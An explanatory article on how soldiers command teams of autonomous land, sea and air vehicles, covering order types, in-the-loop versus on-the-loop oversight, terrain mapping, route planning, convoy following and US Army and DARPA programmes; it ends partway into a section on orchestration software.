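# Human command of teams of autonomous land, sea and air vehicles: what soldiers can direct and the limits of their control

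## What it means to command a team of autonomous vehicles

Armed forces have used uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles for decades, mostly with at least one person steering each vehicle. They now want one soldier to direct a team, meaning several vehicles that share a task, find their own way and divide the work. The operator gives the team its tasks and watches it. The commander has legal authority over the mission and may be a different person.

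The U.S. Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026), guidance from the Army's vice chief of staff, warns that constant observation and deadlier weapons leave less time to decide. It also places soldiers' judgment at the centre of war. These two ideas are in tension, because machines often gain speed by not waiting for a person's judgment. UA.News' *US Army issues new guide to modern warfare* reports that the guidance foresees autonomous ground, air and coastal vehicles on dangerous supply routes. Supply is a useful example of what an operator decides.

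### An invented river crossing

The following case is invented. An infantry company holds the far bank of a river and needs ammunition, water and medical stores before dawn, but the bridge is down. The commander, a captain, orders a supply column across, and a single operator, a sergeant, has twelve vehicles for the job. Four ground vehicles carry the loads. Six small aircraft look ahead and relay radio messages. Two boats can each ferry one ground vehicle at a time, so each boat must make two loaded trips. One ground vehicle also carries a machine gun, and a village stands a little way downstream.

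How much the sergeant has to do depends on the kind of order she gives. (A machine "decides" here only in the sense that its program settles a choice she has left open.)

She could drive one boat herself by teleoperation, which means continuous manual control from a distance. She watches video from the boat and works its throttle and rudder, correcting for the current. She chooses every speed and heading, and the boat's electronics only turn the movement of a stick into motor power. This may well be the best method for an awkward landing. But the other eleven vehicles wait while she drives, and if the video drops out, nobody is steering the boat.

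She could instead give waypoints, which are points on a map that a vehicle must pass in order. She chooses the path, and the vehicle steers itself from one point to the next. The vehicle can get into trouble where the map is incomplete. If she unknowingly puts the third point in a bog, a ground vehicle that can only follow points will drive into it, or stop at its edge and stay there. *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (Oliverio, 2026), published in Military Times, reports that soldiers planned flight routes for small drones at Fort Bragg in August 2026, in a trial called Project Sandhills 2.0. Planning routes is at least close to waypoint control.

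A commander who assigns a task states the result she wants, such as moving a load to a particular landing. She still decides which vehicle does which job, and in what order, but the vehicle's software picks the route and avoids obstacles such as bogs. Marc Dibernardo and Dave Rowland describe an example in Modern War Institute's *Autonomous Ground Vehicles and the Sustainment Problem*. During an exercise in early 2026, soldiers of the US 82nd Airborne Division loaded a ground vehicle, entered a grid reference and watched it drive off with nobody at a controller.

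Or she could give an intent with limits. She states what must be true at the end, what must not happen on the way, and when the team must come back to her: all four loads on the far bank by five o'clock, no vehicle within 300 metres of the village, no shooting, and a halt and a call to her if a boat breaks down. Within those limits, software then chooses which aircraft scouts, which ground vehicle crosses first, which boat carries it and where it lands. This resembles mission command, the military practice of stating the intent and leaving subordinates to decide how to achieve it. The Cipher Brief's *Autonomy on the Battlefield*, a column for people who buy and fund military technology, describes this approach as delegating control while keeping command. Each of its sample orders sets a boundary, a "defined area" within which the machines may act.

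The limits probably matter more than the intent. Suppose she forgets to mention the village. The order "four loads by five o'clock" doesn't rule out landing there, so if the village has the best slipway, a program that searches for the quickest crossing will select it, even though she never chose that landing herself.

### In the loop and on the loop

Military writers say a person is "in the loop" if she must approve an action before it happens, and "on the loop" if the machine acts unless she stops it. The kind of order given to a boat does not determine who can stop it once it is ready to go.

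*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the picture of a loop with a causal test of whether the action would happen if the person did nothing. If it would not, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If it would, but she could still prevent or change it, she is on the loop and works as a switch.

A loaded boat at the near bank could send its operator the message "Ready to cross. Approve?" or "Crossing in 20 seconds. Cancel?" The two screens look almost alike, but if the operator is busy with a stuck ground vehicle, the boat that needs approval stays at the bank and the boat with the countdown crosses. Baum and Laux point out that a widely used scale of automation places these arrangements next to each other, at levels five and six, as though the countdown were just slightly more automatic. They think the person's role has changed in kind, and the example supports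 this. If the operator doesn't respond, requiring approval delays the action, which is a nuisance when the cargo is water and probably what everyone wants when the action is firing a gun.

Even a routine signature counts as a gate if nothing can proceed without it. An operator on the loop who watches a good crossing without intervening has, strictly speaking, caused nothing. Baum and Laux still don't consider her idle, since she would have stopped a bad crossing.

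### Before, during or after the action

On-the-loop control also differs by when the operator acts, and Baum and Laux distinguish three timings. In *synchronous* control, the operator follows the action and can change it before it takes effect, as when she sees a boat drifting towards the village and turns it back. In *asynchronous* control, she reviews a trip afterwards and can change only later ones. If the log shows that a ground vehicle nearly slid off the ramp, for example, she can move the landing for the next trip. In *anticipatory* control, she acts beforehand, for example by drawing a line around the village or setting the strongest current in which a boat may launch.

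Control is synchronous if a commander's changes can reach the vehicles before they act, however long she has to make them. If a crossing plan appears on her screen fifteen minutes before any boat moves, and runs unless she changes it, her control is slow but still synchronous.

Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory control from engineering design mainly by whether the limits on a machine can be revised. A top speed fixed permanently at the factory is part of the design, but an operator exercises control when she marks a forbidden area on a river for one night's mission and can redraw it after seeing how the boats behave. While a boat is out of radio contact, the limits she has already set are her only control over it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) cites a paper from a 2025 research seminar which concedes that real-time oversight of highly autonomous systems "may be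 infeasible" and looks to guardrails that people set in advance. As the forgotten village shows, such limits cover only what somebody thought of beforehand.

When the operator can exercise control depends partly on where the team's decisions are made. Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich (2026), in *Centralized Control Architecture for Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, apply the scheme to swarms, large teams whose members coordinate with one another. If a central computer assigns the work, a person can approve single decisions, supervise in real time or set limits beforehand. If the vehicles decide among themselves, Özcan and Thomas-Friedrich consider approval of single decisions virtually impossible and real-time supervision a poor fit, which leaves setting limits beforehand and reviewing decisions afterwards.

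They recommend central control, with spare command nodes, for missions in which failure would be grave. Their ratings are qualitative and based on earlier comparisons rather than a trial of their own, so the ranking deserves modest weight. It is harder to dismiss their point that vehicles that coordinate without a centre cope best with broken communications but are the hardest for an operator to follow.

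### Why autonomy is not one quantity

None of the twelve vehicles can be usefully described by a single level of autonomy, because the level differs between functions. For example, the ground vehicle with the machine gun steers itself around holes in the track, but the operator can halt it, so she is on the loop for steering. It follows a route she set and may not leave it without her approval, so she is in the loop for route changes. The vehicle has no autonomy over its gun, which stays locked whatever its sensors detect.

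Baum and Laux make the same point with a car whose driver has a different role in each of three tasks. The car waits for the driver's confirmation before changing lanes, but picks its own detours unless the driver overrules it. In an emergency it brakes too fast for any driver to step in, although the driver may have adjusted the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand.

Armies already field systems in which people control some functions and software controls others. *Without a Standard for Autonomy, the U.S. Military Will Get Lost* (Yamada and Schaefer, 2025) describes autonomy as layered, using the example of Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack with over a hundred drones. People tasked and launched the drones, while software handled navigation and timing and kept the drones out of one another's way. Military Times reported that the Fort Bragg trial put autonomous trucks beside an anti-drone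 turret that needed a person's authorisation to act. The US definition of an autonomous weapon system is also based on specific functions, the selection and engagement of targets, so a truck that only drives itself does not meet it.

### From one vehicle to a formation

In September 2026 Rowland, a retired US Army colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, described how an army might go from using one such vehicle to using many. According to Oliverio's summary, they argue that a few robots change little, but that enough of them, on enough missions, could change how a whole brigade of several thousand soldiers fights. That could not happen if every vehicle took up a soldier's full attention, so they describe four steps: soldiers operate single systems, then supervise several, then coordinate teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and eventually command autonomous formations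 through mission command.

The steps describe what a soldier directs, and they do not correspond one-to-one with the four kinds of order. A soldier could supervise three vehicles by waypoints or by tasks, but nobody could command a whole formation by joystick.

Operating single vehicles is ordinary practice in the war in Ukraine. The U.S. Army's *Let's Make Innovative Ideas*, by Rowland and Hester, reports that Ukraine sends large numbers of cheap ground vehicles on supply runs near the front, a job the U.S. Army mostly gives to crewed vehicles. It also notes that most of the Ukrainian vehicles are still remotely controlled or have only limited autonomy. A Modern War Institute article, part of a series led by the retired general James Mingus, describes how Ukraine's 3rd Separate Assault Brigade attacked a fortified Russian position near Kharkiv using only drones and ground robots. The absence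 of soldiers from the assault does not show that the machines were autonomous, because it leaves open how many people were controlling them.

A field trial described by Dibernardo and Rowland offers limited evidence about supervising several vehicles. An airborne brigade used four autonomous ground vehicles for more than fifty runs, several of them longer than nine kilometres. Distribution time on the drop zone fell by 52 percent. One eight-kilometre run took supplies to a sniper team that had gone 36 hours without food, and the soldiers used a vehicle as a decoy on the way. This is good evidence that a soldier can give a vehicle a task and leave it to carry it out. But Dibernardo and Rowland do not report one soldier supervising all four at once, or how many runs failed or needed help. They also leave open how the vehicles would manage in heavy woods, mud or deep ruts. Both men argue for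 wider use of the vehicles, and Dibernardo serves in the brigade's support battalion.

Teams that mix crewed aircraft and drones have an uneven record. In Iraq in 2006, the Army paired Apache attack helicopters with drones to find roadside bombs, and an officer who was there thought he was seeing the future of warfare. A later ten-year effort to make Apaches and Shadow drones work together ended in failure in 2025. In *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade*, Steckler (2026) attributes this partly to a habit of treating drones as accessories to helicopters, and partly to the Army underestimating how hard it is for drone and helicopter platoons to fight together.

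A recent simulation went better. In an Army Research Laboratory study reported by Military Times, 13 soldiers spent two weeks operating a crewed control vehicle, two robotic combat vehicles, an aircraft and the small drones they shared, against a human-controlled enemy force. They adapted quickly, and the workload they reported stayed stable as the missions grew more complex. Because 13 people shared the work, the study is evidence of how a crew divides tasks, but it provides little evidence of what one sergeant could do with twelve vehicles.

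Command of autonomous formations is still at the planning stage. MeriTalk's *Army Taps Futures Command for Autonomy Overhaul, Plans Corps-Level Testing* (2026) lists units that the Army's corps, its largest field formations, are to test, including an autonomous watercraft company, an autonomous breaching company and an autonomous armoured reconnaissance company. The Army wants to field its priority systems by fiscal year 2028.

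### Control on paper and in fact

An army can truthfully say that a human remains in control at each of these steps, but it is harder to determine which decisions the soldier still actually makes.

If the rules put the sergeant in the loop for every move and each of her twelve vehicles requests approval once a minute, she has five seconds per request and no time to look at the river. She will press "approve" without checking. Baum and Laux call this rubber-stamping and say it is not oversight, because an overseer must be prepared for the work and able to monitor the machine and step in. They add that a person on the loop who can really intervene may protect people better than one who is in the loop as a formality. The same doubt applies to the countdown, because twenty seconds to cancel a crossing don't help if she spends them steering the other boat.

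Written descriptions of autonomous vehicles can also understate the work people do. *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (War on the Rocks, 2024) gives a first-hand account of a Ukrainian reconnaissance unit using a camera drone that counted as autonomous in June 2022. To fly it, eight people drove into no-man's-land, set up a communications array and held their position for several hours. Electronic warfare operators had to survey the radio environment before anyone could plan the drone's path, and analysts had to interpret its pictures. The article's writer had also watched robotic systems with nobody on the loop keep shooting at targets they had already killed and get stuck at a farm gate.

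## How vehicles map terrain, choose routes and follow a leader

A robot can get stuck at a farm gate because its sensors missed the gate, because its map put the gate in the wrong place, or because its software found the gate but had no way round it. All three failures look like a stopped dot on the operator's screen, but they arise at different steps in a process that every self-driving vehicle repeats as it moves. Sensors measure the surroundings, and software estimates where the vehicle is. The software adds the measurements to a map, scores each patch of the map by how hard it is to cross, and searches for an easy route. A controller turns the wheels to follow that route while another program checks for collisions. An error in an early step affects every step after it.

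### Sensors and position

Off-road vehicles usually carry cameras, which record colour and texture but give distance only indirectly, and lidar, which measures distance directly by timing reflected laser pulses. Lidar cannot measure the ground behind whatever the pulse hits. *Autonomous Off-road Navigation over Extreme Terrains with Perceptually-challenging Conditions* (2021) reports that, during a long test campaign, vehicles also missed obstacles in the blind spots between sensors and had trouble with obstacles no bigger than the sensors' measurement noise.

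To put a measurement on a map, the vehicle also needs its own position. A satellite receiver provides this where the signal is usable. Otherwise, software adds up the vehicle's movements from its starting point, a method called odometry, and small errors accumulate. If the software overestimates each metre travelled by one centimetre, the error reaches 20 metres after two kilometres.

Agha, Otsu and colleagues (2025), in *An Addendum to NeBula*, describe how robots in a team exploring mines and caves track their own movement. They built the system for a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Each robot makes several estimates of its movement from lidar, cameras, radar, wheel rotation and other sources. Software tests each estimate, restarts any that has failed and combines the rest according to their quality.

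Their robots also keep two estimates of their position, a smooth one for steering and a corrected one for the map. The smooth estimate drifts over time, while the corrected one is more accurate over long distances but can jump. For example, the software might recognise a junction and move the robot three metres to the left on the map. The robot itself hasn't moved, so a controller that used the corrected estimate would swerve for no reason.

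### When two maps disagree

Merging maps from several vehicles means finding objects that appear in more than one map and shifting or turning the maps until those objects line up. At the sergeant's river crossing, a ground vehicle records a pier of the broken bridge 100 metres east of the landing, and an aircraft records the same pier at 104 metres. If the ground vehicle's position has an error of about one metre and the aircraft's an error of about three, a standard method weights each measurement by the inverse of its squared error. The ground vehicle's figure counts nine times as much, so the merged map puts the pier at 100.4 metres. Everything else the aircraft recorded near the pier, including the bog, moves with it.

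Errors in heading distort a map more than errors in position. If a vehicle's heading estimate is wrong by two degrees, an object 200 metres away appears on the map seven metres from its true position. Practical systems therefore match many features and correct the vehicle's whole recorded track, so that the result doesn't depend on a single feature such as a pier.

If the aircraft had put the pier at 120 metres, the gap would be more than six times what the two stated errors could explain. Either the vehicles would have measured different piers or one position estimate would have failed. Averaging would be the worst response, because it could leave the bog on the map twice, with a strip of apparently dry ground between the copies. It is safer to keep the maps separate and show the operator the conflict.

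A shared map can also record the team's own robots as obstacles. In *MOSAIC*, a system for one operator and five exploration robots, each robot must filter its teammates out of its own obstacle map (Oberacker, Richter and colleagues, 2026). Otherwise, if a robot pauses in a gap for a minute, the map will permanently show the gap as blocked.

### What a patch of ground costs

Software divides the map into small cells and gives each a traversability score, an estimate of how safely and easily a vehicle can cross it. The software calculates slope, steps and roughness from the measured shape of the ground, but it usually needs a neural network trained on examples to tell gravel from water. *RoadRunner* (2024) predicts traversability and elevation directly from several cameras and lidars. Its training data came from an off-road driving system at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, so it may have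 learned some of that system's mistakes.

One terrain score can't serve every vehicle, because a boulder or hill that tips one over may be passable for another, as *Verti-Arena* (2025) points out. Whether a vehicle can cross an obstacle also depends on its speed. In *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026), a real vehicle accelerated and jumped a ditch, while its software correctly rated a tall fence as impassable at any speed. When the researchers adjusted the settings to imitate a slow vehicle, it went round the ditch. In a snow-filled natural ditch, the same method took 40 percent as long as a more cautious one.

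So a mixed team should probably share heights and surface types, and let each vehicle's software calculate its own scores. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) gives some support for this. Its software learned from fewer than 2,000 samples collected by one model of vehicle, then drove a different model fitted with the same sensors, with no noticeable loss of performance. The researchers switched vehicles because the second one's position estimates had drifted so badly during data collection that they could not reliably match its measurements to the ground.

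Vehicles have trouble detecting a ditch under tall grass because laser pulses reflect off the grass and none return from the ditch. *An Open-Source LiDAR and Monocular Off-Road Autonomous Navigation Stack* (2026) reports that its software could not tell high grass from trees or rocks in its hardest simulation, and so chose poor routes. The developers propose adding a program that classifies grass as passable, but say ditches remain difficult because the data is missing. If they fixed only the grass problem, a vehicle that used to avoid the whole field would drive into the ditch. A partial remedy is for the route planner to penalize map cells where the sensors have never measured the ground itself, and for the vehicle to cross them slowly.

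Mud can look like a safe track when it is flat, smooth and brown, with a hedge on either side. Sensors return plenty of data, but none of it shows the danger. *Ambient awareness for agricultural robotic vehicles* (2021) found that image software had a similar problem with water, as it could not distinguish a puddle from a lake, and suggested adding radar, map data or forbidden zones. Driving on mud gives the best evidence about it, though the vehicle that does so may get stuck. If the wheels turn faster than the vehicle advances, they are slipping, and software can mark that ground as less suitable for every vehicle behind.

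### Choosing a route

The route search uses a penalty per metre. Starting from the vehicle's cell, it records the lowest known total penalty for reaching each neighbouring cell, extends the route with the lowest total first, and stops when it has established the lowest total for reaching the goal. The resulting route is the best on that map as measured by the penalties, so its quality depends on them.

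Suppose a ground vehicle can reach the landing across 800 metres of wet field or along 1,500 metres of road. Each metre of wet ground adds 3 points to a route's total, each metre of road adds 1, and the route with the lower total is better. The road totals 1,500 points and the field 2,400, so the vehicle takes the road. But an enemy position overlooks 1,000 metres of the road. If someone adds a penalty of 1 point for every metre in view, the road's total rises to 2,500.

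| | Wet field | Road |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | 800 × 3 = 2,400 | 1,500 × 1 = 1,500 |
| Enemy view | 0 | 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 |
| Total | 2,400 | 2,500 |

The vehicle now takes the field instead of the road, and whoever set the penalty has made a tactical decision. They have judged that a metre under observation is as bad as an extra metre of road, and that it is better to risk the vehicle getting bogged than coming under fire. A captain would normally expect to make that judgment herself. If the penalty came with the software, an engineer made the judgment months earlier without knowing about this road.

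Small changes in the inputs also reverse the result. The planner chooses the road again if the penalty is 0.8, or if the cost of the field rises from 3 to 3.2, a difference too small for anyone to measure in mud. The operator could better judge the choice if her screen showed the runner-up, its total and the item that made the difference, because "field, 2,400" alone doesn't show how close the two routes were.

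Penalties are also a poor way to forbid something. If the software adds 5 penalty points per metre inside the 300-metre limit around the village, a shortcut through 100 metres of it adds 500 points to the route's total, and the search will take the shortcut whenever the detour would add more than that. To prohibit entry, the software must remove the map cells inside the limit from the search. The program may then find no route, in which case it has to stop and report that to the operator.

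### Steering without hitting anything

Vehicles commonly use two planners to drive. In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation* (2026), a long-range planner sets waypoints to the goal, and a short-range planner steers between them and avoids obstacles using live sensor data. As the vehicle moves, the short-range planner continually simulates many slightly different sequences of steering and throttle, predicts where each would take the vehicle, and favours those that score best. The researchers tested the combination on a real vehicle at up to 2 metres per second, a fast walk.

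In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) drove a full-size vehicle faster by predicting how wrong each simulated path might be. Their planner penalises the possible consequences of that uncertainty. A sharp turn might end in a slide, for instance, but the slide matters only if there is a tree beside the track. They had tried penalising uncertainty directly, but this was hard to tune because some uncertainty is unavoidable at high speed and harmless in an open field. Over miles of varied ground, the vehicle slowed in tight places and sped up in open ones with almost no retuning. An earlier version relied on speed limits near hazards, which made it slower and less safe.

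Some of the vehicle's behaviour would puzzle an operator. When it could not go forward on a steep hill, it sometimes rolled backwards in forward gear, which saved the time of a gear change. An operator who saw this on screen might well stop the vehicle.

Sensor range also limits speed, because a vehicle must be able to stop within the distance its sensors cover. At 10 metres per second with a half-second delay, it travels 5 metres before the brakes act. Braking at 3 metres per second squared then takes 10² / (2 × 3), or about 17 metres, for a total of about 22 metres. If mud halves the braking, the total rises to about 38 metres. At 5 metres per second on firm ground, it is less than 7 metres. The half-second is the machine's delay, and a person who has to notice the danger first needs longer. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes a one-fifth-scale vehicle that drives off road at 6 to 10 metres per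 second. Its speed is limited to about 10 metres per second partly by sensing range and partly by smearing in the sensor data, which makes its position estimate worse.

To avoid moving obstacles, the software has to estimate where a person or car will be in a few seconds and leave room for error. Vehicles on the same team are easier to avoid because they can share their planned paths, but they can still block each other. If two vehicles meet on a narrow ramp and each is programmed to wait for the other, both wait indefinitely. A fixed rule, such as letting loaded vehicles go first, prevents this.

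### In the air and on the water

An aircraft's map needs a third dimension and must specify what height is measured from. An aircraft that holds 50 metres above its take-off point will fly into a hill in its path that rises 60 metres above that point. Wind also makes the time and energy a route takes depend on the direction of travel, which a single score per map cell cannot represent. In still air, a small aircraft flying at 15 metres per second can travel three kilometres out and back in under seven minutes. With a wind of 10 metres per second along the route, the upwind leg alone takes ten minutes and the whole trip twelve, so a battery sized for seven minutes would run out during the upwind leg.

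The simplest way for the sergeant's six aircraft to avoid one another is for each to fly in its own altitude band, with gaps between the bands to allow for measurement error and gusts. The aircraft then need a separate rule for crossing between bands. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop and wait, so its software must always keep a turn or a climb available.

A river's current moves a boat even when its engine is off. Suppose the river is 200 metres wide and flows at 1 metre per second, and the boat travels at 2 metres per second through the water. If the boat points straight across, it arrives after 100 seconds, 100 metres downstream. To land directly opposite, it must point 30 degrees upstream, and the crossing takes about 115 seconds. An engine failure halfway across is worse, because the boat drifts with the current, whereas a truck can safely stop.

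Boats must also obey the international collision regulations. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both turn to starboard (right). When their paths cross, the one with the other on its starboard side gives way, and the other normally keeps its course and speed. A planner that turns whichever way disrupts its route least may turn left into a vessel that is correctly turning right, or slow down when the other crew is relying on it to hold its course. An autonomous boat therefore has to keep clear of other vessels in a way their crews can predict.

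### Following a leader

In leader-follower driving, uncrewed vehicles repeat the path of a lead vehicle at a set distance. If a soldier drives the lead vehicle, she does much of the work of judging the terrain and choosing the route. *Sharing the Load* (2025), a field report on two rovers that carried one load between them, calls this kind of arrangement hierarchical because the leader makes the planning decisions.

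A follower can steer along positions that the lead vehicle's computer logs and sends back during the drive. This works even when a bend or dust hides the leader. But it depends on the two vehicles' position estimates being consistent. If the leader's estimate is one metre too far left and the follower's is one metre too far right, the follower drives two metres off the leader's track while its display shows no error.

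A follower can instead use its sensors to measure the distance and direction to the vehicle ahead, which requires no shared coordinates or log. However, dust or a bend can make it lose track of that vehicle, and a follower that simply aims at the vehicle ahead cuts corners, because the straight line between them runs inside the curve. Combining sensor tracking with a log covers some of these gaps. *Sharing the Load* mentions an earlier two-car convoy that did so on gravel roads, and another system in which the follower could leave the leader's path to avoid an obstacle.

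Gap control sets the distance between vehicles, often as a fixed length plus an amount that grows with speed. Five metres plus one second of travel gives a gap of 15 metres at 10 metres per second. That is enough if the truck ahead brakes normally, because both trucks brake at the same rate and the follower closes the gap by only the 5 metres it travels before it starts braking. If the truck ahead hits a mine and stops instantly, the follower needs 22 metres to stop. A 25-metre gap is safer, but it stretches a column of ten 10-metre trucks to 325 metres and leaves more room for other traffic to get in.

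### How errors grow down a column

When each truck follows the one ahead, it also repeats that truck's errors. Suppose the leader swings two metres sideways to avoid a hole, and each follower swings a tenth wider than the truck ahead. The first follower swings 2.2 metres, the second 2.42, and the seventh about 3.9. On a narrow track, that could put the seventh follower in the ditch, even though each truck added only a small error.

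*Course-Referenced Lateral Control of Trail-Following Convoys* (Kumar, Li and Darbha, 2026) shows that errors can build up along a convoy even at a gain of exactly 1, where no vehicle exaggerates the error of the one ahead. Each vehicle adds a small error of its own, and if it follows only the vehicle ahead, it also inherits all the earlier ones. On a road that ends turned or shifted sideways from where it began, the errors can grow without limit as the column gets longer. If the leader stays exactly on the track and seven followers each add 20 centimetres of error in the same direction, the last is 1.4 metres off the track.

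Their remedy is for each vehicle to steer along a weighted mixture of the leader's trail and that of the vehicle ahead. The errors stay bounded, however long the column, if the weight on the vehicle ahead multiplied by the largest gain is below 1. With equal weights and a gain of 1.1, the product is 0.55, and the two-metre swing grows to 2.2 metres, then 2.31, and levels off at about 2.4.

Kumar and colleagues also show that a change of load alters how much steering a truck needs in a curve, so a truck that has unloaded half its ammunition will run slightly wide or slightly inside on every bend. They propose software that estimates the correction while the truck drives through curves. They tested all this only in a simulation of eleven vehicles, not with real trucks or in real mud. The remedy also requires every follower to receive the leader's trail, so the last truck depends on a radio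 link to the first.

### A car, a wrong turn and a lost leader

If a civilian car pulls into the column, a truck that follows by sensor may track the car instead of its leader and go with it at the next turning. A truck that follows recorded positions keeps to the right path but has to brake for the car, as do all the trucks behind it, while the front of the column drives on. If the car turns off, the delayed trucks can catch up along the recorded trail. If it stops, someone has to decide whether the trucks may go round it. Waiting could be wiser where there may be mines beside the road, since the leader's wheel tracks are the only ground known to be safe.

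If the lead vehicle takes a wrong turn, the vehicles behind follow it. Software could compare the leader's path with the planned route and raise an alarm when the two differ. It shouldn't stop the column by itself, because the driver may have left the route on purpose to avoid an ambush. If she has made a mistake, she has to turn round a line of driverless trucks once she realises it.

The worst case is a destroyed leader. The recorded trail ends at the wreck, so the trucks behind stop there if their gap was long enough, leaving them stationary where the enemy is attacking. They could reverse along the trail, which they have just driven safely, or switch to following a second crewed vehicle. Either option works only if it was arranged before the column left and the trucks can detect that the leader is lost, which is difficult because a broken radio and a dead crew can look the same from the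 second truck.

### The US Army's follower trucks

The Army tested these ideas for six years. Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan had driven its interest in robotic convoys, and in 2017 it set up the Expedient Leader Follower programme to put robotic driving kits on heavy supply trucks. The main trial was with the 41st Transportation Company at Fort Polk, Louisiana, which was issued 60 systems, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service.

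*The Future is now at JRTC* (Johnson, Rothblatt and Overton, 2021) describes a crewed lead truck that controlled four uncrewed followers, by day and night, on and off roads. The goal for the 2030s was nine followers behind an escort vehicle with a driver, a vehicle commander and a gunner. One hit could therefore kill everyone controlling the column. Johnson's figure of four followers is preferable to the nine that Military Times (2021) reported as already typical, because she commanded the company.

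According to Military Times, soldiers had ridden along for at least 2,000 unmanned miles, about 3,200 kilometres, over several years. The leader dropped electronic "breadcrumbs" and the followers tracked them. The trucks did not stop at stop signs or turn left by themselves, but copied the lead truck. If they met an obstacle or ambush, a soldier could take over and drive round it, which is not possible when the cabs are empty. Neither account gives the number of times soldiers took over, so the mileage is little evidence of how well the trucks drove.

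Johnson and her co-authors wrote that the trucks had driven on any surface as though each had a full crew. They expected six companies to have the equipment and the Army to start activating the additional units in fiscal year 2023. Instead, the Army closed the programme that year. Breaking Defense's *Army closing down ‘leader-follower’ robotic truck development, eyeing commercial solutions* (2023) reports that the trucks were to return to ordinary use without their robotic equipment. One contractor, Robotic Research, had received $53.1 million for the last sixty months of work. The Army said it would look for commercial products through a new programme, the Autonomous Transport Vehicle System, and did not announce a technical failure.

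That programme has moved slowly. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Autonomous Navigation Kits* describes a plan for three companies to fit kits to 41 trucks. Breaking Defense's *Army picks Carnegie, Forterra for autonomous logistics truck prototyping* (2025) reported that by February 2025 two companies were going forward and officials hoped to have trucks in the fleet as soon as 2027. Defense Daily's *Army Picks Carnegie Robotics To Be Autonomy Provider For Heavy Logistics Trucks* names Carnegie Robotics as the eventual winner and gives a smaller aim of having prototypes with one unit by the middle of fiscal year 2027.

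### RACER and driving without a leader

DARPA's RACER programme, which began in 2021, paid research teams to write software for driving across rough ground without following a leader, and gave them identical vehicles to test it on. DARPA's *RACER’s off-road autonomous vehicles teams navigate third test* (2023) describes more than 55 driverless runs in the Mojave Desert in March 2023, with a safety operator in a chase vehicle. The vehicles reached about 25 miles per hour (40 kilometres per hour). They covered 246 miles in 24.6 hours, an average of 10 miles per hour, which is more useful than the top speed for planning a supply run.

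The next experiment, in Texas in late 2023, was a better test of unfamiliar ground because the teams had no earlier data from the area and no practice before the official courses. DARPA's *RACER Speeds Into a Second Phase With Robotic Fleet Expansion* (2024) reports more than 30 runs and 150 miles with nobody aboard, at up to 30 miles per hour, through trees, creek crossings and partly hidden ditches. Night runs went equally well. A 12-ton tracked vehicle also covered 30 miles, but it followed a set route to test its basic controls, an easier task.

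DARPA said people had to interact with the vehicles less often in the Mojave test than before, and it set lower intervention rates as a goal for the second phase, but neither announcement included the number of interventions. An operator with several vehicles would want that number most, because intervening every two miles is a very different job from intervening every 50.

The RACER program was near its end by January 2026. DARPA's *RACER’s finish line* (2026) describes two trials with soldiers. In October 2025, Army engineers used the tracked vehicle with a rocket-launched charge that clears a lane through a minefield. In November, cavalry soldiers sent smaller vehicles on long reconnaissance runs against a live opposing force. DARPA also says retraining the software for new terrain can now take a day instead of weeks.

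DARPA considers RACER's way of interpreting the ground the programme's main achievement. At the top of a hill, a vehicle's sensors can't measure the far side, and *Ambient awareness for agricultural robotic vehicles* lists crests among the places where image software makes mistakes. RACER's software uses ground it has met before to predict what probably lies beyond, and slows the vehicle when something looks unusual. Some prediction is necessary because a vehicle that stops at every crest is slow and easy to shoot. But the prediction will occasionally be wrong, and at 30 miles per hour the vehicle needs about 37 metres to stop, assuming the same delay and braking as before.

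Research groups from RACER founded companies, including Field AI and Overland AI. Overland AI (2026) supplied the four vehicles in the 82nd Airborne Division exercise and reports that three of them covered 12 kilometres to help move a command post. This is limited evidence of convoy driving, because it comes from the seller and includes no record of interventions. *USMC awards $20 million contract for first autonomous ground vehicles* (Seck, 2026) describes the Marine Corps' June 2026 award as a first-of-its-kind production contract. Breaking Defense reports that the Army is still assessing how reliable commercial autonomy is, and gave three companies $15.5 million to fit their software to infantry vehicles for that assessment.

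Test conditions explain much of the difference between impressive and cautious results. In *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026), a full-size vehicle crossed rough terrain at 5 metres per second, but it had the terrain and obstacles stored in memory, satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres, and a safety driver. The test measured control on difficult ground but not the ability to detect obstacles such as ditches. The self-driving cars now on trial at two Army bases also start from known ground, because human drivers first spend weeks mapping approved routes, as Nieberg (2026) reports in *The Army is testing self-driving vehicles at bases in Georgia and Texas*.

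Most recent convoy trials have used short columns. Truck News' *Kratos completes cross-country autonomous platooning deployment* gives the company's account of a run from North Carolina to San Diego, in which one autonomous truck with a safety rider aboard followed a lead truck with a driver. With only one follower, errors could not build up from vehicle to vehicle along a column. In the Mojave in July 2026, a small crew in a command vehicle directed a robotic rocket launcher and a robotic resupply vehicle, according to EIN Presswire's *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence*. Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026) adds that 20-ton driverless trucks took part in the same exercise, and that batteries in drones and other robots struggled in heat of up to 50.5 degrees Celsius.

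In November 2026, soldiers in Hawaii tried resupply vehicles from six companies. MeriTalk's *Army Plans Up to 6 Autonomous Resupply Agreements* reports that some of the systems evaluators had seen lacked the mobility for the terrain or carried their weight too high to stay stable. A route planner can't fix those faults, but an accurate traversability score would keep such a vehicle off slopes it can't handle. The Army's evaluators thought a vehicle that struggled in the jungle might still be useful in Europe.

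## How an order is turned into tasks for each vehicle

Orchestration software turns an operator's order into tasks for individual vehicles and tracks them. An order such as "find a crossing and watch both banks" doesn't specify a vehicle, a height, a finishing time or the destination that a route planner needs. The software has to supply these details before the vehicles can act on the order.

### One order from start to finish

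The software first interprets the order by replacing its words with places and quantities. A "crossing" could be a ford for the ground vehicles or a pair of landings for the boats. "Watch" could mean that a camera covers every part of a 500-metre stretch of bank at least once a minute until five o'clock. Some of these details come from what the sergeant entered earlier and some from defaults. The software should prompt her for the rest.

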